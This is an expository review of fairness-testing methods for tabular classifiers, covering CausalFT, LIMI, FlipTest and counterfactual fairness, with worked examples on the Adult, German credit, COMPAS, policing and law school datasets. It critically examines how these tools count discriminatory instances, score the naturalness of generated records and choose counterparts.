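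Even so, some of the counts seem impossible. Under the strict definition, if one member of a valid pair is a test record, the other must be the same record with a different protected attribute. With two sexes, each test record can belong to only one such pair. The German credit data has 1,000 records, 300 of them for testing, so it allows at most 300 valid pairs for gender. Du and Chen report an average of 3,953 pairs for the five-layer network, 704 of them invalid, which leaves about 3,250. The original data combines sex with marital status in a field of five codes, but using that field would raise the limit only to 1,200. The count for COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, also seems too high, with more than 4,300 valid pairs from about 1,850 test records.

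So "matches" must mean something looser than an exact match with a real, held-out person. The pool of partners may include artificial records. CausalFT is described as searching "other pairs of the original seeded samples", and the generator may have built the second record in each of those pairs. If so, some of the new partners are as artificial as the ones they replace. This is unclear from the paper, and until it is resolved, the repair rates are weak evidence that real counterparts exist.

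If every valid pair contained a test record, testers would have little need to search. They could flip the sex in each of Adult's 13,567 test records to get every possible pair for that attribute. Trying every other age in each record would take about a million predictions, which is a small job for models of this size.

### What a repaired pair establishes

If the new partner is a real person, the pair shows that changing one field would change the model's decision about that person. This is better evidence than a pair of invented records. It is weaker evidence of how often the model discriminates, because CausalFT accepts a partner only if the model gives it a different decision.

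For sex this makes little difference, since there is only one candidate. For age there may be many. If a record has ten real counterparts of other ages, and each has a 5% chance of a different decision because the model is slightly erratic, the chance that at least one differs is 40%. CausalFT would then report a repaired pair without recording any counterparts that received the same decision. This is consistent with the strict definition, which requires only that some such x′ exists, but it gives more opportunities for a finding when an attribute has many values. CausalFT counts a repair as failed both when all of a record's counterparts receive the same decision, which is some evidence of fair treatment, and when the record has no counterparts, which is no evidence either way.

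Pairing an artificial record with a real one also does not guarantee that the artificial record is plausible, although Du and Chen argue that it makes the record respect the constraints between features. The real record does respect them, but the artificial one has a different protected attribute, which can conflict with the values the two records share. If the real record belongs to a man whose relationship is "husband", his artificial partner must be a female husband, because any other relationship would break the strict definition. The married woman in the second example is probably also a female husband, since she matches a real married man on everything but sex.

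CausalFT treats a husband-and-wife pair even more strangely. Relationship is the companion feature for sex in Adult, so the relaxed search can produce a pair in which both fields change together. Akash and colleagues would regard this as the proper counterfactual, but CausalFT classes it as invalid and searches the data for a female husband or a male wife. It will hardly ever find one, so it will usually discard the plausible pair. If that pair showed that the model scores wives below husbands, the evidence is lost, which may cause a false negative. The strict definition does less harm for race, which is less closely tied to the other features in Adult.

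Du and Chen place no constraints between the protected attribute and other features because such constraints "can impose unfair discrimination". They give the example of very talented students who graduate from university at an unusually young age. If a filter removed every young graduate, a tester could not notice that a model mistreats them. This is a good argument against constraints based on what is usual, but a weaker one when the meaning of a value rules out a combination, as "wife" does for a man in Adult.

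### Retraining on corrected pairs

Du and Chen also used the pairs to make models fairer. When the model gave the two members of a pair different decisions, they assigned the label of the record from the test data to its artificial partner. They then retrained the model with the corrected pairs and ran CausalFT on it again.

For gender in Adult with the six-layer network, the share of generated records that were discriminatory fell by 21 percentage points, from about 36% to 15%. Accuracy fell by 5.2 points. The F1 score, which balances missed positive cases against false alarms, rose by 3.3 points. Du and Chen attribute this rise to the additional positive examples. For this network, the largest drop in discriminatory instances was 29 points, and the largest loss of accuracy was 5.8 points.

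Much of this improvement would have happened without CausalFT. Compared with retraining the same network on pairs from a base generator alone, CausalFT lowered the share of discriminatory records by only 3.3 more points, and accuracy was 2.9 points lower. The retest also somewhat favours CausalFT, because the same tool supplied the training pairs and measured the result, and because the corrected pairs include records from the test data, which the retest uses for its starting points.

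The correction assumes that the swap preserves the label, but medical cases show that this is not always true. Even when it is true, the procedure makes the two decisions equal without checking which was right. Suppose the model wrongly refused a real woman and accepted her artificial male copy. If that refusal is used as her label in the pair, retraining teaches the model to refuse both.

A female husband is also of limited use in training. The record gets the same label as the real husband it was copied from, so the network learns to ignore the sex field when the relationship is "husband" but learns nothing about how husbands should compare with wives. It could stop using sex, continue to favour husbands and still look much fairer on the retest, which counts discriminatory instances with relationship held fixed. The results for Adult are at least compatible with this. The share of discriminatory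 records fell by well over half, while the gap between men and women in favourable predictions shrank by only about 30%.

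## LIMI: generating records that resemble the training data

*Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LIMI, a tool that tries to keep artificial records close to the data from the start, whereas CausalFT looks for real partners after its search has produced artificial records. LIMI generates records with a generative adversarial network and concentrates on those near the tested model's decision boundary. Xiao, Liu and colleagues present it as the first method for generating natural discriminatory instances. "Natural" here means that the generated records, taken together, have much the same statistics as the original data.

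### From random numbers to a test pair

The generator in such a network turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a record. Similar vectors usually give similar records, so a tester can change a record gradually by moving its vector in one direction. LIMI looks for the direction in which the tested model's decision changes from refusal to acceptance. It needs the model's decisions and confidence scores, but no access to its inner workings. The procedure has six steps:

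1. Train the generative network on the data. Xiao and colleagues use CTGAN, a network designed for tables, which takes about 13 minutes to train.
2. Draw a million latent vectors, turn each into a record and let the tested model label it. Keep the vectors whose labels have a confidence above 0.7, and resample them to get 50,000 for each decision.
3. Fit a linear boundary between the two sets of vectors. Points on it satisfy w·z + b = 0, where w has unit length.
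4. Move every original vector z straight onto the boundary: z₀ = z − (w·z + b)w.
5. Add a neighbour on each side, at a distance of 0.3: z₀ + 0.3w and z₀ − 0.3w.
6. Decode the three vectors into records, change the protected attribute in each and query the model on both versions. Stop at the first of the three whose decision changes.

For example, suppose z contains only two random numbers, with z = (2, 1), w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1. Then w·z + b = 1, so z is a distance of 1 from the boundary, and subtracting w moves it to z₀ = (1.4, 0.2). The neighbours, z₀ ± 0.3w, are (1.58, 0.44) and (1.22, −0.04). LIMI reaches the boundary in one step, whereas earlier generators take many small ones.

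LIMI includes the neighbours because the real boundary is not a straight line. For a neural network trained on Adult, the linear boundary ranked a random accepted vector above a random refused one 86% of the time, but on the small German credit dataset the figure was only 68%. Even a rough boundary helps a good deal. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the linear boundary with a random one, the average number of instances found on Adult fell from 56,637 to 8,418.

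They argue that the resulting records will be natural because a trained model's decision boundary lies close to most real data. This seems doubtful for Adult, where three quarters of people earn $50,000 or less and a good model is confident about many of them. The realism probably comes mostly from the generator, which has learnt to turn almost any vector into something like a census record.

### Counts and naturalness scores

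Xiao and colleagues gave each tool up to an hour to test a six-layer neural network trained on Adult. With gender as the protected attribute, the results were:

| Tool | Instances found | Naturalness score |
|---|---|---|
| LIMI | 86,065 | 80.98% |
| ExpGA | 40,877 | 41.20% |
| NeuronFair | 12,791 | 63.93% |
| EIDIG | 12,503 | 63.45% |
| ADF | 11,540 | 63.79% |
| Aequitas | 3,484 | 50.53% |
| SG | 1,806 | 43.23% |

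LIMI found 9.42 times as many instances as the other tools on average across all the paper's experiments, but its lead over the best of them is often smaller. On a random forest with the same data and attribute, LIMI found 13,360 instances and ExpGA found 10,283. In the table above, both tools found roughly 40 instances a second, and LIMI's total is higher mainly because it ran for about 34 minutes and ExpGA for about 17.

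The count also depends on where LIMI searches. Xiao and colleagues point out that a slight change is enough to flip a decision near the boundary. A model can therefore produce many instances there whether it gives sex a tiny weight or a large one. A useful control would be to add an hour to the working week instead of changing sex. If that flipped as many decisions, the instances would mostly show that the records were close to the boundary.

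The naturalness score compares a sample of the instances with the original dataset. It is the average of two averages:

score = ½ · (mean agreement of single columns + mean agreement of pairs of columns)

For a categorical column, agreement is 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between each category's share in the real and generated data. If 33% of the real people and 43% of the generated people are women, the agreement is 90%. For a numerical column, agreement is 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For a pair of numerical columns, the score compares their correlations in the real and generated data. For any other pair, it compares the share of each combination of values.

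On this measure, LIMI scored at least 80% in all seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, and on average 19.65 percentage points more than the other tools. But a score of 81% is hard to interpret, because real people near the decision boundary, who have middling chances of a high income, also differ from the population as a whole. A set made up entirely of such people would score below 100%, and the paper gives no score for one. Part of LIMI's 19-point shortfall may therefore come from selecting borderline cases rather than from generating unnatural records.

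### Impossible records in a natural set

A high score does not rule out impossible records, because it describes the set as a whole. Suppose someone copied 20,000 rows of Adult and swapped the sex values of 900 husbands and 900 wives. Then 9% of the records would describe female husbands or male wives, but every column would have the same distribution as before. The agreement between sex and relationship would drop by 9 points, but that is only one of the 78 pairs formed by the 13 columns used here, and the pairs make up only half of the score. The score would lose about 0.06 points from that pair, and a little more from small shifts in other pairs involving sex.

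Other work confirms that resembling the training data is not enough to make a record realistic. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026) checked records against rules that forbid certain combinations, such as a doctorate held by someone under 17. It examined four tools that alter a record until a model's decision changes while trying to keep the record plausible, two of which use generative networks that model the data. On ten Adult records, every valid output of all four tools broke at least one rule, and the average number of rules broken was between 3.5 and 4.1.

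LIMI was not among the four, ten records is a small sample, and many of the rules were mined from the data. Dahal and Kacker found a much lower failure rate with a diffusion model, a network that learns to restore records from noise. When it rebuilt Adult records for the opposite sex, 17% broke the researchers' mined rules. The two rates are hard to compare because the rules differ, but in both cases a method that had learnt from the data still produced records that failed when checked individually.

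### The partner that LIMI does not check

A more serious problem is that the partner of each decoded record is still a plain flip, and the naturalness score leaves it out.

When sex is flipped in Adult, a generator that imitates the dataset closely would produce more invalid pairs than one that fills in fields at random. About 40% of the people in the dataset are husbands and about 5% are wives, so if LIMI imitated the data perfectly, about 45% of its test pairs would contain a female husband or a male wife. A tool like Themis picks the relationship at random from six values, two of which are husband and wife, so only a third of its pairs would have this fault. The share among the pairs LIMI reports may be higher or lower, since it keeps only those with different decisions.

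Xiao and colleagues defend the plain flip by measuring how strongly the protected attributes correlate with the other features. The average correlation is 0.09 on Adult and at most 0.10 on the other three datasets, so they conclude that the protected attributes are not significantly correlated with any other feature. A low average doesn't show this, because one feature could still be strongly correlated. With 12 other features, one correlation of 0.64 and eleven of 0.04 also average 0.09. They also used Spearman's method, which compares rankings, but the values of the relationship field have no natural order.

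Mutual information can be used for categories with no natural order, and it shows a strong link between sex and relationship in Adult. Dahal and Kacker give a value of 0.27 for the pair, and they treat anything above 0.1 as too high for changing the protected attribute alone. Given Adult's proportions of men and women, 0.27 means that knowing someone's relationship removes about 43% of the uncertainty about their sex. Race in Adult stays within the 0.1 limit, so LIMI's results for race are easier to trust than its results for sex.

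A photograph has no "gender" field to flip, so LIMI's version for images fits a second linear boundary, between the latent vectors of men and women, and reflects each vector across it. The network then generates an image from each of the two vectors. In a test of a smile detector, 50,000 attempts produced about 5,000 discriminatory pairs. The same reflection might work for tables, though it could change other features along with sex.

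A tester can also repair the partner by rebuilding it with TabChange, which takes about 46 minutes to train for sex in Adult. The tester could also adapt Asael and colleagues' method, in which a solver finds the nearest record that satisfies all the rules while leaving chosen fields unchanged. If the tester fixed sex at its new value, the solver would have to adjust the relationship field. Asael and colleagues developed the method to explain individual decisions and did not try it on fairness pairs, but it removed every violation in their experiments.

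### Retraining on LIMI's instances

Xiao and colleagues also retrained the neural networks on the original data plus a random selection of each method's instances, equal to 30% of the original data's size. They then flipped the protected attribute in every original record and measured the share of decisions that changed. For race in Adult, retraining on LIMI's instances reduced this share from 16.3% to 8.6%, compared with 13.1% for NeuronFair's and 16.0% for ExpGA's. Accuracy dropped from 88.2% to 87.0% with LIMI.

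Retraining on LIMI's instances reduced this share by 32.8% on average across the datasets, and by 45.7% when the test used random inputs. The gap between groups in the rate of favourable decisions shrank much less, by 9.9% on average, and for race in Adult it fell from 0.09 to 0.08. Retraining made the networks less sensitive to the protected field but left most of the difference between groups.

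In a replication, Akash and colleagues ran LIMI on twelve neural networks trained on Adult and found between 24,386 and 74,169 discriminatory instances in each, compared with at most 8,348 for Themis. Retraining on LIMI's instances reduced the count in every network, by 9% to 85%. But in three of them, the F1 score fell to 0.00 and accuracy to 76%, which is what a network would get by predicting a low income for almost everyone.

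A network that always gives the same answer could hardly discriminate, because changing the sex in a record would not change the answer. Yet the paper lists 11,208 or 11,209 remaining instances for each of the three. Either these counts are wrong or they do not measure the retrained network's behaviour as the paper describes, so the reductions are weak evidence of greater fairness.

Retraining on LIMI's instances made three of twelve networks collapse, while retraining on Themis's less natural, random records made only one of the same twelve collapse. Akash and colleagues warn that retraining can cause a collapse when the added instances lie outside the data distribution, but that can't be the whole explanation for these results.

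LIMI may be more useful as a first stage for other tools. Xiao and colleagues fed its instances to existing local searches, which then found about 1.65 times as many instances as before. Akash and colleagues used LIMI's instances to learn the regions in which Remi blocks automatic decisions.

### Whether failures on unnatural inputs matter

Xiao and colleagues regard unnatural instances as misleading because they are unlikely to occur in practice. Chen and colleagues share this concern and add that most generators do not limit how much they change a record. A tester might reply that an unrealistic record can still expose a faulty rule that may also apply to real people.

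Whether a failure on an unrealistic record is evidence of bias against real applicants depends on the model. Suppose a scoring program adds up points and subtracts two from every female applicant. If it accepts a ten-year-old boy and refuses an otherwise identical girl, a tester can detect the penalty as clearly as with a pair of adults. In a neural network, the effect of sex may vary with the other inputs, so the same failure might not be evidence of how the model treats adults. A tester can often find out by replacing the record's unrealistic values with ordinary ones and flipping sex again, because if the decision still changes, the unrealistic values were not the cause.

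The figures in *Latent Imitator* suggest that random inputs, though unnatural, understate discrimination. Before retraining on the Adult dataset, changing race altered the decision for 7.1% of random inputs and 16.3% of the original records, while changing age altered it for 10.7% and 26.9%. The rate was also higher on the original records in the German credit, bank marketing and medical datasets, though sometimes only slightly. Perhaps most random records lie far from the decision boundary, where changing one field doesn't alter the decision.

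So reporting the rate for random inputs would have understated how often these models respond to the protected attribute in real people's records. A directed search can still exaggerate the problem. Flipping the protected attribute in an original record may also produce an impossible one, though this seldom happens when only race changes.

Testers can measure the rate of discrimination on the original records without a generator. LIMI adds many more cases of the same general kind, which is useful for retraining or for exploring a small dataset. It is less useful for estimating how often the model discriminates, because it deliberately selects records near the decision boundary.

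### Whether realism removes rare people

A generator that stays close to the training data could also leave out real but unusual people. American Indians and Alaska Natives make up about 1% of the Adult dataset. If a generator never produced records for them, the race column and the 12 pairs of columns that include it would each lose about one point of agreement, and the overall naturalness score would fall by only about 0.1 points. Xiao and colleagues do not report how well LIMI represents small groups.

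Research on outlier detection, which looks for records that differ from the rest, raised a similar worry. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) argues that the majority's habits tend to define mainstream behaviour, so a detector may pick out minorities more often. *FairOD* (2020) makes the same point about systems that flag people for police inspection, where the extra inspections can produce further skewed data.

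*Picket* (2020), which describes a filter for corrupted records, compared the shares of clean records that the filter kept from majority and minority groups in two demographic datasets, including Adult. The shares differed by less than 0.05 for most attributes. That is fairly reassuring, but a filter that kept 95% of the majority's clean records and 91% of the minority's would still discard the minority's almost twice as often.

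More recent evidence comes from *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026). Its method, DensityFlow, searches for changes to a record that would turn an unfavourable prediction into a favourable one, giving priority to changes that lead to regions where the training data are dense. In the paper's Adult training data, women make up 15% of the high earners. When DensityFlow started from a woman's record, the resulting record was still a woman's in 43% of cases.

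The paper treats this figure as a sign that the method does not force women into the male majority. The figure is less reassuring for a fairness tester, because the method changed the sex of more than half of the women. But it does not prove that the preference for dense data caused those changes. If the model favours men, changing sex may simply be an easy way to raise the predicted income.

Rules mined from data carry more of the same risk, because they can forbid anything the dataset does not contain. One example rule in the paper by Asael and colleagues excludes Manhattan homes with more than four bedrooms, although such homes exist. A rule about people could similarly exclude a rare combination of race, age and occupation. Neither that paper nor Dahal and Kacker's gives violation rates by demographic group, so it is unclear whether their checks reject minorities more often.

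A tester could measure this by running a check on real records that were not used to build it. Rejecting any of these records would be a mistake unless the record contained a recording error. Comparing rejection rates across groups would show whose records the check tends to remove.

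## FlipTest: comparing people with realistic counterparts

LIMI still flips the protected attribute to get the second record in each pair. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) instead compares each woman with a counterpart who resembles the men in the data. The two may differ in several features, so they do not meet the strict definition of an individual discriminatory instance.

### Moving one group onto another

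FlipTest chooses counterparts by optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. Suppose a dataset contains n women, x₁ to xₙ, and n men. Optimal transport assigns each woman xᵢ a different man, f(xᵢ), in the way that minimises the average cost:

(1/n) Σ c(xᵢ, f(xᵢ))

The cost c measures how much two people differ. Black and colleagues add up the absolute differences between their features and square the sum, so a difference of 1 in one feature and 2 in another gives c = 9. The assignment uses every man exactly once, so the counterparts as a group have the same features as the men. But a woman isn't always matched with the man most like her, because matching him with someone else may lower the total cost.

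The exact assignment is slow to compute for large datasets and provides no counterpart for a woman outside the data. It is also unstable. When Black and colleagues kept one person fixed and redrew the other 499 in the group, that person's counterpart changed a good deal between draws.

They therefore approximate the assignment with a generative adversarial network. Its generator, G, receives a woman's record instead of random numbers and produces her counterpart. It learns by minimising this loss, in which both sums run over all the women:

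L = (1/n) Σ D(G(x)) + (λ/n) Σ c(x, G(x))

D is the discriminator's score, which here is low for records that look like real men, so the first term pushes the counterparts towards the male distribution. The second term is the average cost of moving each woman, and λ sets its weight. If λ were zero, G could turn any woman into any plausible man, and if λ were very large, G would leave the women almost unchanged. Black and colleagues prove that if a generator reproduces the male distribution exactly and minimises the loss, it is an optimal transport map.

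A trained generator only approximates this, and its errors can change decisions. To measure the effect, Black and colleagues tested a deliberately erratic model on two groups that had identical distributions for every feature it used. With unlimited data, an exact mapping would have changed no decisions, but the generator changed 315 out of 10,000. A single changed decision is therefore weak evidence about that person.

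### Hair length and work experience

The paper's main example uses an artificial dataset in which job applicants have two features, hair length and work experience. Women tend to have longer hair and less experience. The hiring model receives both features but not gender, so a tester has no gender field to flip. The model was trained with a method meant to equalise hiring rates between women and men. In a test on 10,000 women and 10,000 men, it hired 30% of the women and 27% of the men.

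FlipTest collects the women whose decisions differ from their counterparts' into two flipsets. With h(x) = 1 for "hire" and 0 for "reject", they are:

- the positive flipset, F⁺: women with h(x) = 1 and h(G(x)) = 0;
- the negative flipset, F⁻: women with h(x) = 0 and h(G(x)) = 1.

The positive flipset contained 1,215 women and the negative flipset 715. Together they make up 19% of the women, compared with about 3% in the test of the generator's errors.

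FlipTest produces a transparency report to suggest why the decisions differ. For each feature, it averages the difference between the people in a flipset and their counterparts, and separately averages the sign of that difference. It then ranks the features by each average to show which changed most and which changed most consistently in one direction.

The women in the positive flipset had hair 1.6 standard deviations longer than their counterparts' and 0.6 standard deviations less experience. The model's weights were 1.4 for hair and 1.2 for experience, so hair raised their scores by about 2.2 relative to their counterparts' and experience lowered them by about 0.7. The women in the negative flipset had hair 0.5 standard deviations longer but 1.3 standard deviations less experience, so hair raised their scores by about 0.7 and experience lowered them by about 1.6. They were rejected because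 they had less experience, which an employer can usually justify considering. The positive flipset is better evidence of discrimination, which in this case harmed men.

The women in the negative flipset also had shorter hair than the average woman, which fits an earlier finding that this kind of model harms short-haired women. But comparing these women with their male counterparts can't isolate that harm, because the men's hair was even shorter.

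### Equal hiring rates and unequal decisions

Suppose ten women and their ten counterparts apply for a job:

| | Counterpart hired | Counterpart rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Woman hired** | 1 | 3 |
| **Woman rejected** | 3 | 3 |

The employer hires four of the women and four of the men, so the hiring rates are equal. Yet six of the ten women receive a different decision from their counterparts, three in each flipset. In general, the number of women hired minus the number of men hired equals the size of F⁺ minus the size of F⁻. Black and colleagues prove that, for an exact mapping between groups of equal size, the flipsets are the same size if and only if the hiring rates are equal.

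This relationship holds for any one-to-one pairing, even a random one, so the difference between the flipsets gives no more information than the hiring rates. FlipTest adds the size and membership of each flipset, which depend on who is paired with whom. If each hired woman in the table were paired with a hired man, both flipsets would be empty.

Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *Fairness Through Matching*. They prove that every model that treats two groups equally overall corresponds to some transport map between them. Their method lets a developer choose the map, then trains a model to give similar predictions to the people the map pairs. They warn that a careless choice of map can produce an unreasonable model even when the groups' overall results are equal.

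The relationship also provides a check on the generator. In the hiring example, a gap of three percentage points should make the flipsets differ by about 300 members, but they differ by 500. Therefore, about 25% of the artificial men were hired, compared with 27% of the real ones. When Black and colleagues mapped the men onto the women instead, the flipsets had 1,075 and 774 members, a difference of 301.

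### Drug arrests in a policing model

The second study uses Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which the city compiled to identify people likely to be involved in violent crime as victims or perpetrators. Black and colleagues built a biased model on purpose, so that they would know what FlipTest should find. With both features scaled to have the same variance, it marks a person as high risk if

−53 · age + 25 · narcotics arrests > 65.

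Race is not an input, but it correlates weakly (0.12) with narcotics arrests. A positive decision is harmful here, so the positive flipset contains the people who may have suffered discrimination.

FlipTest mapped 41,560 Black subjects onto the white subjects. Of the 3,683 Black subjects the model marked as high risk, 1,290 had counterparts it marked as low risk. Only four of the other 37,877 had high-risk counterparts. Narcotics arrests came first in both rankings of the transparency report, so FlipTest identified the feature that the researchers had used to bias the model.

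The size of the effect is less certain. In the opposite direction, 815 white subjects had counterparts with a higher risk label and three had counterparts with a lower one. The net difference is 3.1% of the Black subjects in the first test and, if the reverse test covered the same 16,465 white subjects, 4.9% of the white subjects in the reverse. With exact mappings, both figures would equal the gap between the groups' high-risk rates, though Black and colleagues regard the two directions as consistent. The first generator may not have moved people far enough, in which case FlipTest understated the disparity.

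The transparency report can also point to the wrong feature. Black and colleagues built a second model that used age, narcotics arrests and the number of times a person had been the victim of a shooting or assault. The positive flipset grew to 1,968 people and the negative one was empty. The feature that changed most consistently was the trend in recent criminal activity, which the model did not use.

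### FairTest and the law school data

FairTest, an earlier tool, uses a decision tree to search for subgroups in which a model's output is correlated with the protected attribute. Black and colleagues compared it with FlipTest on an artificial model whose only input was the number of prior arrests. The model labels people with no arrests low risk, people with two or more high risk, and those with one at random. Of the two groups being compared, the first averages three prior arrests and the second averages one.

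FairTest found a correlation between group and output of about 0.25 to 0.29 overall, but a lower one in every subgroup it examined, because its subgroups contain people with similar numbers of arrests and the model treats such people alike. Of the 10,000 people in the first group, FlipTest put 2,572 in its positive flipset and none in its negative one. Everyone in the positive flipset had more arrests than their counterpart, by 1.44 on average.

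Which result is more useful depends on why the groups differ. If the police arrest members of the first group more often for the same conduct, the number of arrests is a proxy, and FlipTest reveals a disparity that FairTest's subgroups conceal. If arrests accurately reflect the risk, FlipTest has mostly found people whose records justify different decisions. A test that changes only group membership would find no disparity in either case, because the model does not receive group membership as an input. Black and colleagues recommend FairTest where the input features can justify a difference in output.

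The law school study compares FlipTest with a causal model that recalculates test scores and grades from assumptions about how race affects them. The model under test predicts whether a student's first-year law school grades will be above the median. Mapping Black applicants to white counterparts changed 835 predictions from unfavourable to favourable, and the causal model changed 811. Neither method changed any prediction the other way. Black and colleagues call the results nearly identical. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) shows that the two kinds of counterpart can coincide under some assumptions.

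The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two methods that raise scores substantially could agree this well without agreeing about individuals. The model gave every Black applicant an unfavourable prediction, so a prediction could only change to favourable. The generator was trained on 1,008 Black applicants, and if the counts refer to them, both methods changed at least 80% of the predictions. The causal model also raised those applicants' LSAT scores more than FlipTest did, by 1.88 standard deviations compared with 1.43.

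### How the distance determines the counterpart

Optimal transport needs a measure of how different two people are, and changing the units of one feature can change the result. Suppose an employer hires anyone with at least six years of experience:

| Applicant | Experience | Hair length | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A | 4 years | 20 cm | Rejected |
| Woman B | 8 years | 40 cm | Hired |
| Man C | 8 years | 5 cm | Hired |
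| Man D | 4 years | 25 cm | Rejected |

With hair length in metres, the assignment that minimises the objective pairs A with D and B with C. The people in each pair have equal experience and get the same decision, so both flipsets are empty. With hair length in centimetres, the best assignment instead pairs A with C and B with D, with an objective value of 722 compared with 1,250 for the first assignment. Both women's decisions now differ from their counterparts', although the employer ignores hair.

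Scaling the features to have the same variance, as Black and colleagues did for hiring and policing, removes the dependence on units. But it also makes a typical difference in hair length count as much as a typical difference in experience, which is hard to defend for most jobs. They did not scale the law school data, so one LSAT point counted as much as one point of grade average. They acknowledge that there are "no easy answers" about which people are similar, and FlipTest can use any cost function.

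Related audits that compare each person with their nearest neighbours have a similar weakness. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) shows that small changes in the features can change who counts as a neighbour, and so change the audit's result, even when the model's predictions stay the same. A tester using FlipTest could repeat the mapping with several reasonable distance measures and report which findings hold for all of them.

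### When the groups have different qualifications

Even with a good distance, optimal transport must match the other group's actual distribution. In one policing test, Black and colleagues mapped only people whose true label was high risk. The 629 white people in this set were all quite young, while the 5,335 Black people varied more in age. Some older Black people were therefore matched with younger white counterparts, whom the model marked as high risk because of their age. As a result, the negative flipset included people whose treatment had little to do with race.

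Realistic counterparts can also hide discrimination. Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024) give an example of a lender in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*:

| Income | Share of men | Men approved | Share of women | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 30% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Low | 60% | 40% | 10% | 20% |

The lender approves 50% of each group, but at every income level it favours men by 20 percentage points. If income were the only feature, optimal transport would pair people by their income rank within their own group. It would pair many high-income women with medium-income men, and both have an approval rate of 60%. It would pair medium-income women with low-income men, and both have a rate of 40%. Overall, 60% of the women would have counterparts with the same chance of approval, 20% would have counterparts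 with a lower chance, and 20% would have counterparts with a higher one. The flipsets would balance, and a tester might miss the discrimination (a false negative).

Ghassemi and colleagues avoid this by comparing the distributions of men's and women's outcomes within each level of a feature that the user considers legitimate, such as income. They measure the gap at each level with a transport distance and combine the results. The method requires enough men and women at every level, and it can still miss discrimination if the chosen feature itself results from unfair treatment.

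For these reasons, Black and colleagues treat a flipset as a starting point for investigation and do not assume that everyone in it was discriminated against. They suggest asking an expert in the field, since an employer may have a good business reason for a disparity.

### Later audits based on transport

Much of the later work makes the counterparts easier to interpret. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2024) presents a method that changes one feature at a time, in the order given by a causal graph. For a Black law school applicant, the method first finds the grade average that ranks as high among white applicants as the applicant's own does among Black applicants. It then finds the matching LSAT score, taking the grades into account. A tester can follow each step, which is difficult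 when a neural network changes all the features at once.

They compared this method with the plain flip, ordinary optimal transport and Fairadapt, another method based on a causal graph. The table shows the average change in predicted score for models that do not receive the protected attribute:

| Data and group | Plain flip | Optimal transport | Fairadapt | Sequential transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
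| Law school, Black applicants | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Adult, women | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, non-white defendants | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

The plain flip must give zero here. The other three methods agree well only on the law school data. For women in Adult, sequential transport gives a difference twice as large as ordinary transport does. In COMPAS, a higher score means a higher predicted risk of reoffending. Ordinary transport suggests that non-white defendants would receive lower scores if they were white, but sequential transport shows no average difference. An auditor who used only one method could reach the wrong conclusion without realizing it.

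Categorical features are also difficult to handle because there is no natural distance between, say, two occupations. In *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals* (2025), Fernandes Machado and colleagues replace a person's category with a set of probabilities predicted from their other features, then transport those probabilities. This avoids putting the categories in an arbitrary order, but it depends on accurate predictions and may require merging rare categories.

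Their example is marital status in the Adult dataset, where about 62% of men and 14% of women are married. Any mapping from women to men that reproduces the distribution of men must therefore give at least 48% of the women a married counterpart even though they are unmarried. If a model predicts higher incomes for married people, many of these women will appear disadvantaged even if the model scores married women and married men identically.

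FlipTest handles only yes-or-no decisions, whereas *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* provides a statistical test for models that predict a number, such as a salary. The test checks whether average predictions or errors differ between groups, so it does not identify the individuals affected.

*Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) divides each person's total difference into two parts. The indirect part is the change in the predicted outcome when the person's other features change to their counterpart's values but group membership stays the same. The direct part is the further change when group membership changes too. Applying this to a model under test would separate reliance on the protected attribute from reliance on features related to it. For the hiring model that does not use gender as an input, the direct part is zero, and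 the tester still has to decide whether hair length or work experience can justify the indirect part.

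## Loan and law school applicants rebuilt with a causal model

FlipTest finds a woman's counterpart by matching the distribution of women to that of men. A causal model starts from claims about what causes what. If sex affects salary and salary affects savings, a woman's male counterpart should have a different salary and therefore different savings. Anything that sex doesn't affect stays the same.

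In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues based a definition of fairness on this idea. A model is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have made the same prediction had that person belonged to another group, with all the effects of that membership included.

### Three steps for a law school applicant

Their main example uses a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. It records each student's race, sex, undergraduate grade-point average (GPA), LSAT score and average grade in the first year, which a school might want to predict when choosing whom to admit. In one of their causal models, race and sex each shift a student's GPA by a fixed amount, and a background factor ε accounts for the rest:

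GPA = b + w₁ · race + w₂ · sex + ε

The LSAT score has an equation of the same form. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fitted equations give Black women an average GPA of 3.0 and an average LSAT score of 30, and white women averages of 3.3 and 37. A tester can then build the white counterpart of a Black woman who has a GPA of 3.4 and an LSAT score of 33:

1. Infer the background factors (abduction). Her GPA is 0.4 above the average for her group, and her LSAT score is 3 points above it.
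2. Change the attribute (action). Set race to white, and leave her sex and both background factors alone.
3. Recompute the effects (prediction). Her counterpart has a GPA of 3.3 + 0.4 = 3.7 and an LSAT score of 37 + 3 = 40.

The tester runs the school's model on both records and compares the predictions. In general, let Ŷ be the prediction, A the protected attribute, X the other features and U the background factors. The model is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome y and every other group a′,

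P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The arrow in the subscript marks the value the tester sets the attribute to. The conditions after the bar are the same on both sides because both sides describe the same real person. The formula uses probabilities because a tester often can't determine U exactly. In a second causal model, for example, a hidden quantity called "knowledge" affects the GPA, the LSAT score and the first-year grade, and the tester can only infer from the data that some levels of knowledge are more likely than others.

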